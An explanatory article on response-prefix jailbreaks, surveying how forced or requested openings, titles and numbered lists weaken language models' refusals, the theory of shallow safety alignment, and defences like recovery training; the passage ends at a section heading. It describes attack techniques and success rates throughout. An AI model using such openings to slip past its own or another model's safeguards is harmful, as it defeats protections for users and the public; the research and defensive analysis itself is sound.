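# Response-prefix jailbreaks: how a forced opening, title or numbered list weakens a language model's refusals, and how models are defended

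## What is a response prefix, and who can set one?

A response-prefix jailbreak controls how a chat model's reply begins so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak is any input or setting that gets around a model's safety training. The response prefix is the first words of the reply, which may be written by the model, a developer or a user. When those words read like agreement or the first line of an answer, many models go on to write the rest. The technique derives from an ordinary feature that several AI companies document for their customers.

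### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the quantity as

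*P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

the probability of the next token *y*ₜ given the request *x* and every token of the reply so far. The formula has no term for where the earlier tokens came from. A word that the model picked and a word that somebody pasted in enter the calculation in the same way.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Ask it for the capital of France and it may answer, or it may add four more quiz questions, since either could plausibly follow. Developers then train it on conversations so that it follows requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Safety training adds refusals. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), this usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, with preference training,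 in which it learns from judgements about which replies are better. The resulting refusals can nearly all start with the same few words. When Qi and colleagues sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's similarly small Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases.

Even after this training, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, just as a base model does. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, treats this as the key to understanding chat models. The conversation on the screen reaches the model as one long string. A chat template supplies the fixed markers that separate the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. These markers can differ even between models built from the same base model,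 such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. An older interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the plain words "Human:" and "Assistant:".

Most templates add a marker after the user's last message to open the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model therefore treats text as the user's or the assistant's based on its position in the string.

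### Prefilling as an ordinary feature

A prefill is text that a user or developer places at the start of the assistant's turn, with no end-of-turn marker behind it. The model continues from the last word. If a developer supplies "Hello, my name is", then in Anthropic's example the model returns "Claude. How can I assist you today?" In the notation above, the developer fixes the first *k* tokens of the reply, and the model begins at token *k* + 1 by drawing from

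*P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ),

where the hats mark the tokens that somebody else chose.

Developers have practical reasons to prefill a response, such as controlling its format. In an example from Anthropic's guide for earlier Claude models, a developer gives Claude a short description of a smart-home device and asks for its name, size, price and colour as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Without a prefill, Claude writes an introductory sentence, then the data, then a closing paragraph that offers more help. A program that expects JSON would fail at the first word. When the developer prefills an opening brace, Claude writes only the data.

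Developers also use prefixes for other routine tasks. *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode*, a guide to the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows a customer-service bot's reply that begins with the prefix "Dear customer, hello,". In Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, the prefix is the first lines of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the model supplies the missing line. Both companies also recommend prefilling when a reply hits a length limit. The developer sends the unfinished text back as the start of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from where it stopped.

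A very short prefix can steer much of a model's answer. *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide by the French company Mistral to its own version of the feature, describes building an assistant that talks like a pirate and always answers in French. Even with several sentences of instructions, some models had trouble keeping to French. The guide then replaces all of these instructions with a three-word French label meaning "French Pirate Assistant:". It recommends using instructions and a prefix together, because a prefix alone can give erratic results. It also presents the feature as a safeguard, using a prefix that promises a careful and respectful answer, and notes that the same principle can make a model answer where it would normally refuse.

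Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a forced opening can begin either the reasoning or the answer. According to Hugging Face, a prefill in the answer field closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot use that block, whereas a prefill in the reasoning field leaves the block open and the model continues reasoning from the supplied words. Alibaba Cloud supports prefilling for many of its Qwen models only when reasoning is switched off. Moonshot AI asks developers who resume a cut-off reply to send the earlier reasoning back with it.

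### Forced and requested openings

Someone who cannot write in the assistant's turn can still ask for an opening, as in "Start your reply with 'Ahoy!' and then explain the tides." Unlike a prefill, which is in place before the model generates any text, a requested prefix appears only if the model follows the instruction, and the model may refuse at the first word.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied requested prefixes under the name "prefix injection". They assumed an attacker who had only a chat interface and could not change the system's instructions or the message history. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of 32 harmful requests when the message also asked for an enthusiastic opening, 6% when it asked for a neutral "Hello!", and 3% when the researchers sent the request alone. These percentages represent about seven, two and one requests, too few for a precise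 estimate, but the gap suggests that the wording of the opening affects whether GPT-4 answers. Claude v1.3, the other main model in the study, refused every request under all three conditions. Wei and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between the aims of a model's training.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded much more often when they enforced the opening directly than when they asked for it in the prompt. This is what one would expect, since a model that is only asked for an opening can refuse to write it.

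Which of the two a person can use depends on their access to the model.

| Access | What the person controls | Possible openings |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded open-weight model | The whole token sequence, markers included | Forced or requested |
| An API that accepts a partial assistant turn | The messages, including an unfinished reply | Forced or requested |
| A chat box | The user's messages | Requested only |

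An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The user also runs the software around the model, so no provider can stop them from writing the start of its reply. Struppek and colleagues point out that the user can also switch off any filter that came with the model. When a program instead calls a model on a company's servers, through an interface called an API, the company decides whether to allow a response prefix. Alibaba Cloud accepts partial assistant turns for many models, including Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta setting that forces the reply to begin with the supplied text. Other providers have withdrawn the option. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, for example, warns developers that prefilling the reply now returns an error.

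A company can prevent users from forcing an opening by applying the chat template on its own server and putting whatever the user types inside the user's turn. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, describe services built this way as protected. The protection covers only forced openings, so a user can still ask the model to begin its reply with particular words.

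### Affirmations, titles and numbered steps

Several kinds of opening can affect whether a model refuses. These examples of the main kinds respond to a request for a lentil soup recipe. An affirmation expresses agreement, as in "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup." A title or labelled header names the document or the speaker, as in "Lentil Soup for Four" or "Recipe:". The start of a numbered procedure gives the first step without an introduction, as in "1. Rinse the lentils".

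Different forms of prefix commit the reply to different things. An affirmation tells the user what comes next, though the reply can in principle take it back in the following sentence. A recipe title comes before a recipe in nearly every text that has one, so a title can commit the reply without promising anything. A numbered step begins the answer itself, and a list normally has a second item. A label can also set the genre of the reply. When Mistral prefilled "Shakespeare:" after a user's greeting, the model sometimes wrote an entire dialogue, as if continuing a play script, and Mistral had to add instructions to get single replies. One opening can combine several of these forms, which makes it harder to tell from a test result which part had the effect.

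### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers compare attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack, as scored by a stated judge. Qi and colleagues, for example, use 330 requests in 11 categories and have GPT-4 decide whether each reply is harmful. As a baseline, they also report the share that get a harmful answer without an attack, which they call the "harmfulness rate". The attack success rate depends on the requests, the number of tries and the judge, and published studies differ in all three.

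Request sets vary in subject and in how plainly harmful they are. Struppek and colleagues' main set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their additional set of 313 covers disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, sexual content and violence. A model may well refuse nearly everything in one set and answer a fair part of the other. For their larger test, Wei and colleagues kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had refused when asked plainly, so the baseline for those models was close to zero by construction.

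The number of tries can change the result more than anything else. Suppose a request draws a harmful reply on 5% of tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five tries and 99.7% with 115. Struppek and colleagues made 115 tries per request, using 23 types of opening in five versions each. Their "best-attack" rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the five versions of the most successful type worked. Their "any-attack" rate is the share for which at least one of the 115 tries worked. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. An any-attack rate near 100% should therefore be reported alongside the no-prefill rate for the same model and number of tries. Wei and colleagues found the same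 effect. No single attack worked on all 32 requests, but at least one of 28 attacks worked on each request.

Measured success rates also depend on the judge. When Vega and colleagues scored one set of replies from Llama-2 (7B) twice, the success rate was 66% with Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text, and 91% with a human reader. In 31% of cases only the reader labelled the reply harmful, and in 6% only Llama Guard did. The researchers suspect that Llama Guard gave too much weight to apologetic phrases and overlooked the content around them. The human labels have limits too, since a single author assigned them and counted a reply as harmful even if the model backed away after giving harmful content. Struppek and colleagues use a stricter test. In their main results, an attack succeeds only if two judge models both find harm and one of them also rates the reply at least 0.8 out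 of 1 for how much it would help. This comes closer to measuring danger, because Vega and colleagues had observed that some "successful" replies were vague or even wrong.

### From prefix injection to prefilling attacks

Before researchers studied response prefixes, widely shared role-play prompts for ChatGPT already asked the model to begin its output with a character's label. Wei and colleagues named and explained this kind of request in July 2023. In December of that year, Vega and colleagues put the opening directly into the assistant's turn of downloaded models and called this a "priming attack". They presented it partly as a faster method, since searching for a disruptive string of characters could take an hour or two per request, while an opening took seconds to produce. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues tied the weakness to safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens. They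 described "prefilling attacks" as an emerging line of work and noted that Claude's interface then offered prefilling too. Wang and colleagues wrote of "output prefix jailbreaks" in 2025, and Struppek and colleagues, who tested 50 open-weight models in 2026, shortened the name to "prefill attacks".

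## Why does the opening of a reply govern what follows?

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the first words of a reply affect the probability of everything that follows. This is true of any reply, but it becomes a safety problem because the usual kinds of safety training mostly change those first words and have much less effect on the text that would follow a different opening.

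### The arithmetic of a forced opening

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its next-token probabilities. For a reply of *n* tokens,

*P*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

When a prefill fixes the first *k* tokens, the probability of the rest is

*P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ, *y*ₖ₊₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁),

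and the first *k* factors have gone. Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, but leaves the probability of the rest of that answer, given the first token, at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the answer in ordinary use. If somebody supplies the first token, the model gives the answer every time.

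Some invented numbers make the case less extreme. Suppose a model opens 98% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and 1% of those replies turn harmful later on. The remaining 2% open in some other way, and 90% of them turn harmful. The overall rate of harmful replies is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0278,

or about 2.8%. Now somebody forces the other kind of opening, and the rate becomes 90%. The model itself has not changed. Both conditional rates, the 1% and the 90%, are what they were before, and the prefill only determined which of them applied.

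A deeper defence would have to lower the 90%. If it fell to 10%, the two situations would look like this:

| Model | Harmful replies in ordinary use | Harmful replies after a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8% | 90% |
| With a deeper defence | 1.2% | 10% |

A safety test that only sends harmful requests would find 28 harmful replies per 1,000 from the original model and 12 from the improved one, a gap that a small test could easily miss. With forced openings, the same test would find 900 and 100. The example assumes that a model continues a pasted opening as it would continue one it wrote itself, but a model may respond differently to words it would almost never have produced.

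A model can also miss its usual refusal opening by chance, without anyone forcing a different one. Raising the temperature, a setting in the software that runs the model, flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. If this raised the share of other openings in the original model from 2% to 10%, and nothing else changed, its overall harmful rate would rise from 2.8% to 9.9%. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. For each model, they used requests that it refuses when the software always picks the most probable token, and sampled replies at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that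 did not refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 43% of samples left the usual refusal opening within four tokens. About half of those switched to a different wording of refusal, and the other half no longer matched any known refusal opening.

### Fluent continuation against safety

The 90% in the toy example is an assumption. The real figure might be high because of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

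A requested prefix weakens refusals in two steps. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction to begin with certain words looks harmless, so the model writes them. Pretraining then makes the model likely to continue with the answer, because in the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows an eager agreement such as "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup." A prefill needs only the second step, because the words are already in the reply. This explanation also fits the weak effect of "Hello!" as an opening, since a refusal can naturally follow a greeting.

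Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules that banned the usual vocabulary of refusals, and it answered requests it would otherwise have refused. When they reversed the rules so that apologies were welcome, it answered none of the harmful requests in the set. The messages had much the same form, which suggests that the change came from the openings the rules allowed. The researchers add that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, because training rewards conflicting goals.

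Their second explanation for jailbreaks, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this as overfitting, in which safety training on limited data fits the patterns in that data and fails on others. Both explanations apply to response prefixes. A harmful request followed by a half-written answer puts fluency in conflict with safety, and safety training rarely includes such cases.

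If models fail to refuse after starting to comply because they have seen few examples of it, then showing them some should help. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* by placing sample exchanges in the conversation before a harmful request with a six-token prefill. Without samples, the attack success rate for Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, was 91.3% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Samples of plain refusals lowered it only to 86.0%, while samples in which the reply began by agreeing and then refused with a "however" lowered it to 6.3%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the "however" samples lowered the rate only from 95.4% to 84.8%.

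This approach also made models refuse more harmless requests. Xue and colleagues attribute its limits to a lack of such turns in pretraining text. Their results are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because a model can copy a pattern in its context regardless of how common the pattern was in training. A direct test would have to vary the pretraining text.

### Shallow safety alignment

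Pretraining can explain why a reply tends to go on as it began, but not why later safety training, which targets harmful answers directly, does not undo the tendency. Qi and colleagues traced this to "shallow safety alignment", meaning safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens a model produces.

The small Llama-2 and Gemma chat models that Qi and colleagues tested opened almost every reply to a harmful request with a stock refusal. To measure the effect of those phrases alone, the researchers sent the same 330 requests to the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training, and prefilled the replies with the phrases. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

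| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base model | Gemma-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the reply with a few words of refusal made a base model nearly as safe, by this measure, as one with full safety training. The apology alone worked least well, perhaps because people also apologise before they help. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making stock refusal phrases very likely after a harmful request and relying on the model's existing tendency to continue them.

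To check whether real safety training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token. They used Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. At position *t* of a reply it is

*D*ₜ = Σ *P*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) × log [ *P*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) / *P*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ],

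where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the two models give identical probabilities, *D*ₜ is 0. The comparison needed harmful text to run along, so the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 330 requests. Both models then received the same request and the same harmful answer up to each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models' predictions had moved back towards those of models with no safety training.

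This predicts that a short prefill should have most of the effect of a longer one, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat it did. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Even with forty tokens, 43% of replies were not judged harmful, so the opening made harmful replies much more likely but did not guarantee them. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 100 requests and also found that success rose with the length of the prefill.

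Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful questions and answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. The researchers then modified the training to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, while constraining later tokens only weakly. With this restriction, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training on the same examples. This is strong evidence that most of the model's safety depended on the first few tokens of its replies.

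Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the Gemma model from 2024, and both are far weaker than the models most people use now. Qi and colleagues chose them because, among open models, their safety training came closest to that of the leading proprietary ones. Later studies have found parts of the same pattern in newer open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of replies and about 0.5 later. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the single token "I" opens the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B, the tokens that do this are "I" and "As". Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 91 refusals on one set of harmful requests began with the same four words. Outsiders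 cannot repeat the divergence measurement on closed models, because it requires the base model's probabilities as well as the chat model's.

A refusal can start before the model writes the stock phrase. Howard and colleagues used a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt to predict almost perfectly whether it would refuse. A forced opening can therefore override a refusal that was already under way, and studies of the model's activations look at how this happens.

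### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training examples. People write the example replies for supervised fine-tuning, and when they decline a request, they do so at once rather than starting to comply and then refusing. The model is therefore trained on many refusals at the start of a reply and hardly any in the middle.

Reinforcement learning, a common form of preference training, has a different gap. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Training can therefore correct only what the model writes. In the toy example, 20 of 1,000 replies open without a refusal, and 18 of those turn harmful and get a bad score. The easiest correction is to make such openings rarer. Once they occur only once in 1,000 replies, the model has almost no examples from which to learn how to recover,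 and the chance that such an opening leads to a harmful reply can stay at 90%.

This account depends on which examples are used in training. Several researchers have since argued that the training signal gets weaker later in a reply, even when the examples are complete refusals.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that after the first words of a refusal, a base model already gives high probability to the words that come next, so training changes those probabilities little. When a model learns to imitate a token to which it already gives probability *p*, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. A refusal's first word with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, while a later word at 99% gets 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if later tokens are nearly certain, both supervised fine-tuning and a widely used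 form of preference training concentrate their changes on the early tokens, and continue to do so over many updates.

They also checked the premise on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of reply. It settled around 0.5, which they describe as high for open-ended text but which is well below the near-certainty assumed in the proof. At 0.5, the push from training is still half its maximum. Training should therefore weaken at later positions in a refusal but not stop, which agrees with the low but non-zero divergence that Bach and colleagues measured there.

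Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different quantity, the expected harm of the finished reply. Let *h*ₜ be this expected harm once the first *t* tokens are known, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. In the toy example, it is 0.028 before the reply begins and either 0.01 or 0.90 after the opening. Young proves that the training signal at position *t* is the covariance between *h*ₜ and the score function, which is the change in the model's parameters that would make the chosen token more likely. Training therefore adjusts a position to the extent that the choice of token there affects how harmful the finished reply is. If every available token leaves *h*ₜ the same, the signal is exactly zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing in the reply affects its harmfulness.

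Young measures the importance of a position by how much of the variance in harm it accounts for, and in the toy example the choice of opening accounts for 57%. Counting a harmful reply as 1 and any other as 0, the variance over all replies is 0.0278 × 0.9722, or about 0.0270, of which the opening accounts for 0.0155. The other 43% comes from replies whose outcome is settled later, so the example has no sharp horizon. For such cases Young gives a bound on the signal instead of a zero. Other things being equal, the signal at a position can grow no faster than the square root of that position's share of the variance.

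Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, and that more data or better optimisation would not deepen it. This claim is stronger than that of Qi and colleagues and needs stronger assumptions. The exact zero requires that the first tokens completely determine how harmful the reply is. The analysis of where training ends up assumes a weak penalty on harm and works out the balance at each position separately. But a language model applies the same parameters at every position, so a change made to improve the first word can also alter much later ones.

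Young's analysis proposes penalizing the model whenever it fails to return to a refusal after someone else has supplied a bad opening. Beyond the harm horizon, this penalty raises the log-odds of refusing by a fixed amount. If that amount is 5, a 1% chance of returning to a refusal at a given point becomes 60%. Qi and colleagues had already tried a practical version by training a model on replies that begin badly and then refuse.

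Bach and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to how training works. On their account, early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a learning signal from many places, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. To look for evidence of this, they examined the tokens that the base model still rated as more probable than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Safety training seems to have changed the model's general writing style near the start of a reply and left more of the old style further on.

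### Theories of how deep alignment should go

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) study how deep alignment needs to be by treating a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A language model fits this description if the state is the entire text so far. Kao and colleagues simplify by assuming that refusal is absorbing, meaning that once a reply enters a refusal, it never leaves. They then ask how much training would bring a model close to that ideal.

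The paper's smallest example has one refusal state and one ordinary state. At each step, a reply in the refusal state stays there with probability 0.7, and a reply in the ordinary state moves into refusal with probability 0.2. Each round of training raises the chance of staying in refusal, from 0.70 to 0.77, then to 0.84, and on towards 1. The theorem gives how many rounds are enough to bring that chance within a chosen distance of 1. For a distance of 0.01, this example needs 65 rounds.

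The formula should be taken loosely, since its "probability" passes 1 in the sixth round unless corrected, and Kao and colleagues rescale the values in their experiments to prevent this. In the example, training strengthens the refusal state but doesn't change the ordinary state, so a reply that starts outside a refusal still has a 20% chance per step of entering one. This is the shallow pattern again, and a prefill makes the reply start outside a refusal. Kao and colleagues also show that a larger group of models can make up for shallower alignment in each member. This result applies to combined systems and doesn't establish a safe alignment depth for a single chat model.

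In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) study "critical windows", short stretches of generation in which some feature of the output becomes fixed. They find these windows by deleting the end of a finished output and having the model write it again. If the cut comes late in a story about a cat, the new version is still about a cat, but if it comes before the first mention of the animal, the new version may be about a dog. Li and colleagues prove that such windows arise whenever generation narrows from a broad family of possible outputs to a smaller one, in both image generators and language models. Whether the model refuses or complies would be one such feature, with its window at the start of the reply.

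Under this theory, the influence of an opening seems less peculiar to safety training. The theory also implies that training on corrections made after the window could teach a model to recover. The evidence that it explains jailbreaks is indirect, though, because Li and colleagues ran their main language-model experiments on mathematics and reasoning problems, where the windows often coincided with mistakes.

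### Replies that change course

Some models do begin to comply and then refuse. If this were common, the opening would matter much less than these theories suggest. Howard and colleagues built a detector that recognises refusals from their first words. Depending on the model, it missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals opened as if complying and declined later. Most of the others deflected the request, pushed back or refused in unfamiliar words. Across all seven models, fewer than 1% of refusals began with apparent compliance. The replies stopped at 128 tokens, so any later switch to refusal would have been missed, but the result supports the idea that models seldom switch from compliance to refusal by themselves and so seldom learn from examples of it.

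In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse once a harmful answer has begun. They generated long harmful answers with a deliberately misaligned model, prefilled the beginnings of those answers and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which Zhang and colleagues count as deeply aligned, kept refusing at longer prefills, but with 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. Open-weight models given recovery training still refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

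In the toy example, the 90% would differ between these models and would depend on how much text someone supplies. This is compatible with the conditional-probability account, which doesn't require every model to follow every opening. But it counts against any version of that account in which safety training can affect only the first few words.

The figures depend on how each study identifies a refusal after the forced opening. Zhang and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they counted a reply that drifted into harmless generalities as a failure to refuse. Struppek and colleagues judged whether replies were harmful. They describe gpt-oss as still vulnerable but with stronger internal safeguards than earlier models, which is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding even for the same model.

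Zhang and colleagues also found that a model that had continued a harmful reply would often refuse if they inserted a second copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply. The harmful text was still there, but the model was now at a position that resembled the start of a turn. Training had apparently tied refusal to that position, although the model could recognise harm throughout the reply.

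Other forms of training affect different parts of the output. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess a request in writing, commit to a decision and only then reply. The effect of training extends across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a model trained to reason about safety diverges strongly from its base model throughout its reasoning and answer on harmful requests, but very little on general ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two training methods by how far each lowers the log-probability of harmful tokens. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the new one, so even the baseline had some effect well beyond the opening. If these are natural logarithms, the typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about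 8,000 times less likely with the new method.

*ShallowDefend* found that training changed the model most near the decision. This fits Young's analysis better than Bach and colleagues', because the decision is where the expected harm of the reply changes most. If training faded simply because late tokens receive a weak signal, as Bach and colleagues argue, the changes should be largest at the first word, whatever the model writes there. The decision also governs what follows it, much as an opening does. When the researchers overwrote it, the safety of the reply moved in the direction of the new decision, although training had made the reply somewhat harder to shift.

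Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of harmful text into a refusal already under way. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it then gave a harmful reply more than 75% of the time. Refusal is therefore not absorbing in the sense Kao and colleagues assume, at least when someone else can write part of the reply. The finding also qualifies the idea of depth, because a model follows the direction of the most recent text it was given. In an ordinary prefill attack that text is the opening, since no other part of the reply exists yet.

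## Do titles and numbered lists act differently from a plain "Sure"?

The best-known forced openings express agreement, as "Sure" does, but a title or the first item of a numbered list can also take the place of a refusal without agreeing to anything. Researchers have measured titles separately and found that small changes in layout can make a large difference. They have not established why, and numbered openings have been studied much less.

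### What each opening makes likely next

The openings below all respond to a request for a lentil soup recipe. The last column shows how the reply could still avoid giving the recipe.

| Opening | Likely next | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup." | Ingredients or a first step | "However, I haven't tested it, so please use a cookbook." |
| "Lentil Soup for Four" | A list of ingredients | A note that the recipe is unavailable |
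| "1." | The first item of some list | A numbered list of reasons for not giving a recipe |
| "1. Rinse the lentils" | "2." and another step | A list that breaks off after one item |

A model can take back an affirmation such as "Sure" more easily than a title or a written-out step, which is already part of the requested document. A bare "1." starts a list without fixing its subject, and refusals can also contain lists. Struppek and colleagues give an example in which a model declines a request and then numbers its reasons.

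Some invented numbers show the difference between agreeing and naming a document. Suppose a user writes "Tell me about lentil soup", and 40% of a model's replies are recipes while 60% are short histories of the dish. The title "Lentil Soup for Four" opens 30% of the recipes but only 1% of the histories. Given that title, the probability that the reply is a recipe is

(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 0.95.

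If "Sure" opens 20% of the recipes and 20% of the histories, then seeing "Sure" leaves the probability of a recipe unchanged at 40%. If the model also sometimes refuses, either "Sure" or a recipe title makes a refusal less likely, because refusals seldom begin with either, but only the title also makes a recipe more likely relative to a history. The same calculation applies to a forced opening, to the extent that the model continues pasted words as it would its own.

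### Consent or a kind of document

A forced opening may weaken refusals because the reply has already agreed to the request, so refusing would contradict it. It may also work by committing the reply to a kind of document, whether or not it expresses agreement. Most openings used in research do both, as in "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup." Separating the explanations requires some openings that only express agreement and others that only set the kind of document.

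| | Names the requested document | Names something else |
|---|---|---|
| With agreement | "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup" | "Sure, here is a poem about lentils" |
| Without agreement | "Lentil Soup for Four" | "Here's a fun fact:" |

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested three of these combinations on harmful requests, using the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B. After an ordinary affirmation, 47% of the replies contained harmful instructions. After an affirmation that promised a poem, the model almost never refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions. In this model, then, neither agreeing to help nor avoiding a refusal was enough to produce harmful content. An opening that promised a fun fact without agreeing to help also led to very few refusals, so the model could be kept from refusing without an affirmation.

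*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested the remaining combination, a title that names the requested document without agreeing to provide it. It used three other small open-weight models, and in each the title succeeded much more often than an attack that adds a disruptive string, found by automated search, to the user's message. A title can therefore weaken refusals without any statement of agreement. It remains unclear how much agreement adds to a title's effect, because neither study tested all four combinations in one model.

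Other results also suggest that agreement alone has a weak effect. Struppek and colleagues found that general agreement succeeded much less often than agreement that named the subject of the request. Kwon found that six affirmative openings cut the refusal rate from 100% to between 0% and 37%, depending on the wording.

Kwon also tried to reverse the effect by strengthening an internal signal that the request was harmful. After a bare "Sure,", this restored refusal in 86% of cases. After a longer opening that promised a detailed guide, the same change restored it in only 6% to 12%. Announcing a document may commit the model to its answer more firmly than agreeing does, but the second opening was also longer, and length has its own effect.

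Titles and affirmations may both work partly by filling the position where the model would normally begin to refuse. In another of Kwon's tests, the forced opening only acknowledged the user's question, without agreeing to answer it or starting a document, and the model complied with 29 of 70 harmful requests. It refuses nearly all such requests when it writes its own opening. Any comparison between a title and an affirmation should therefore include a neutral opening of similar length, to show how much of the effect comes from displacing the refusal.

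### When the prompt fixes the form

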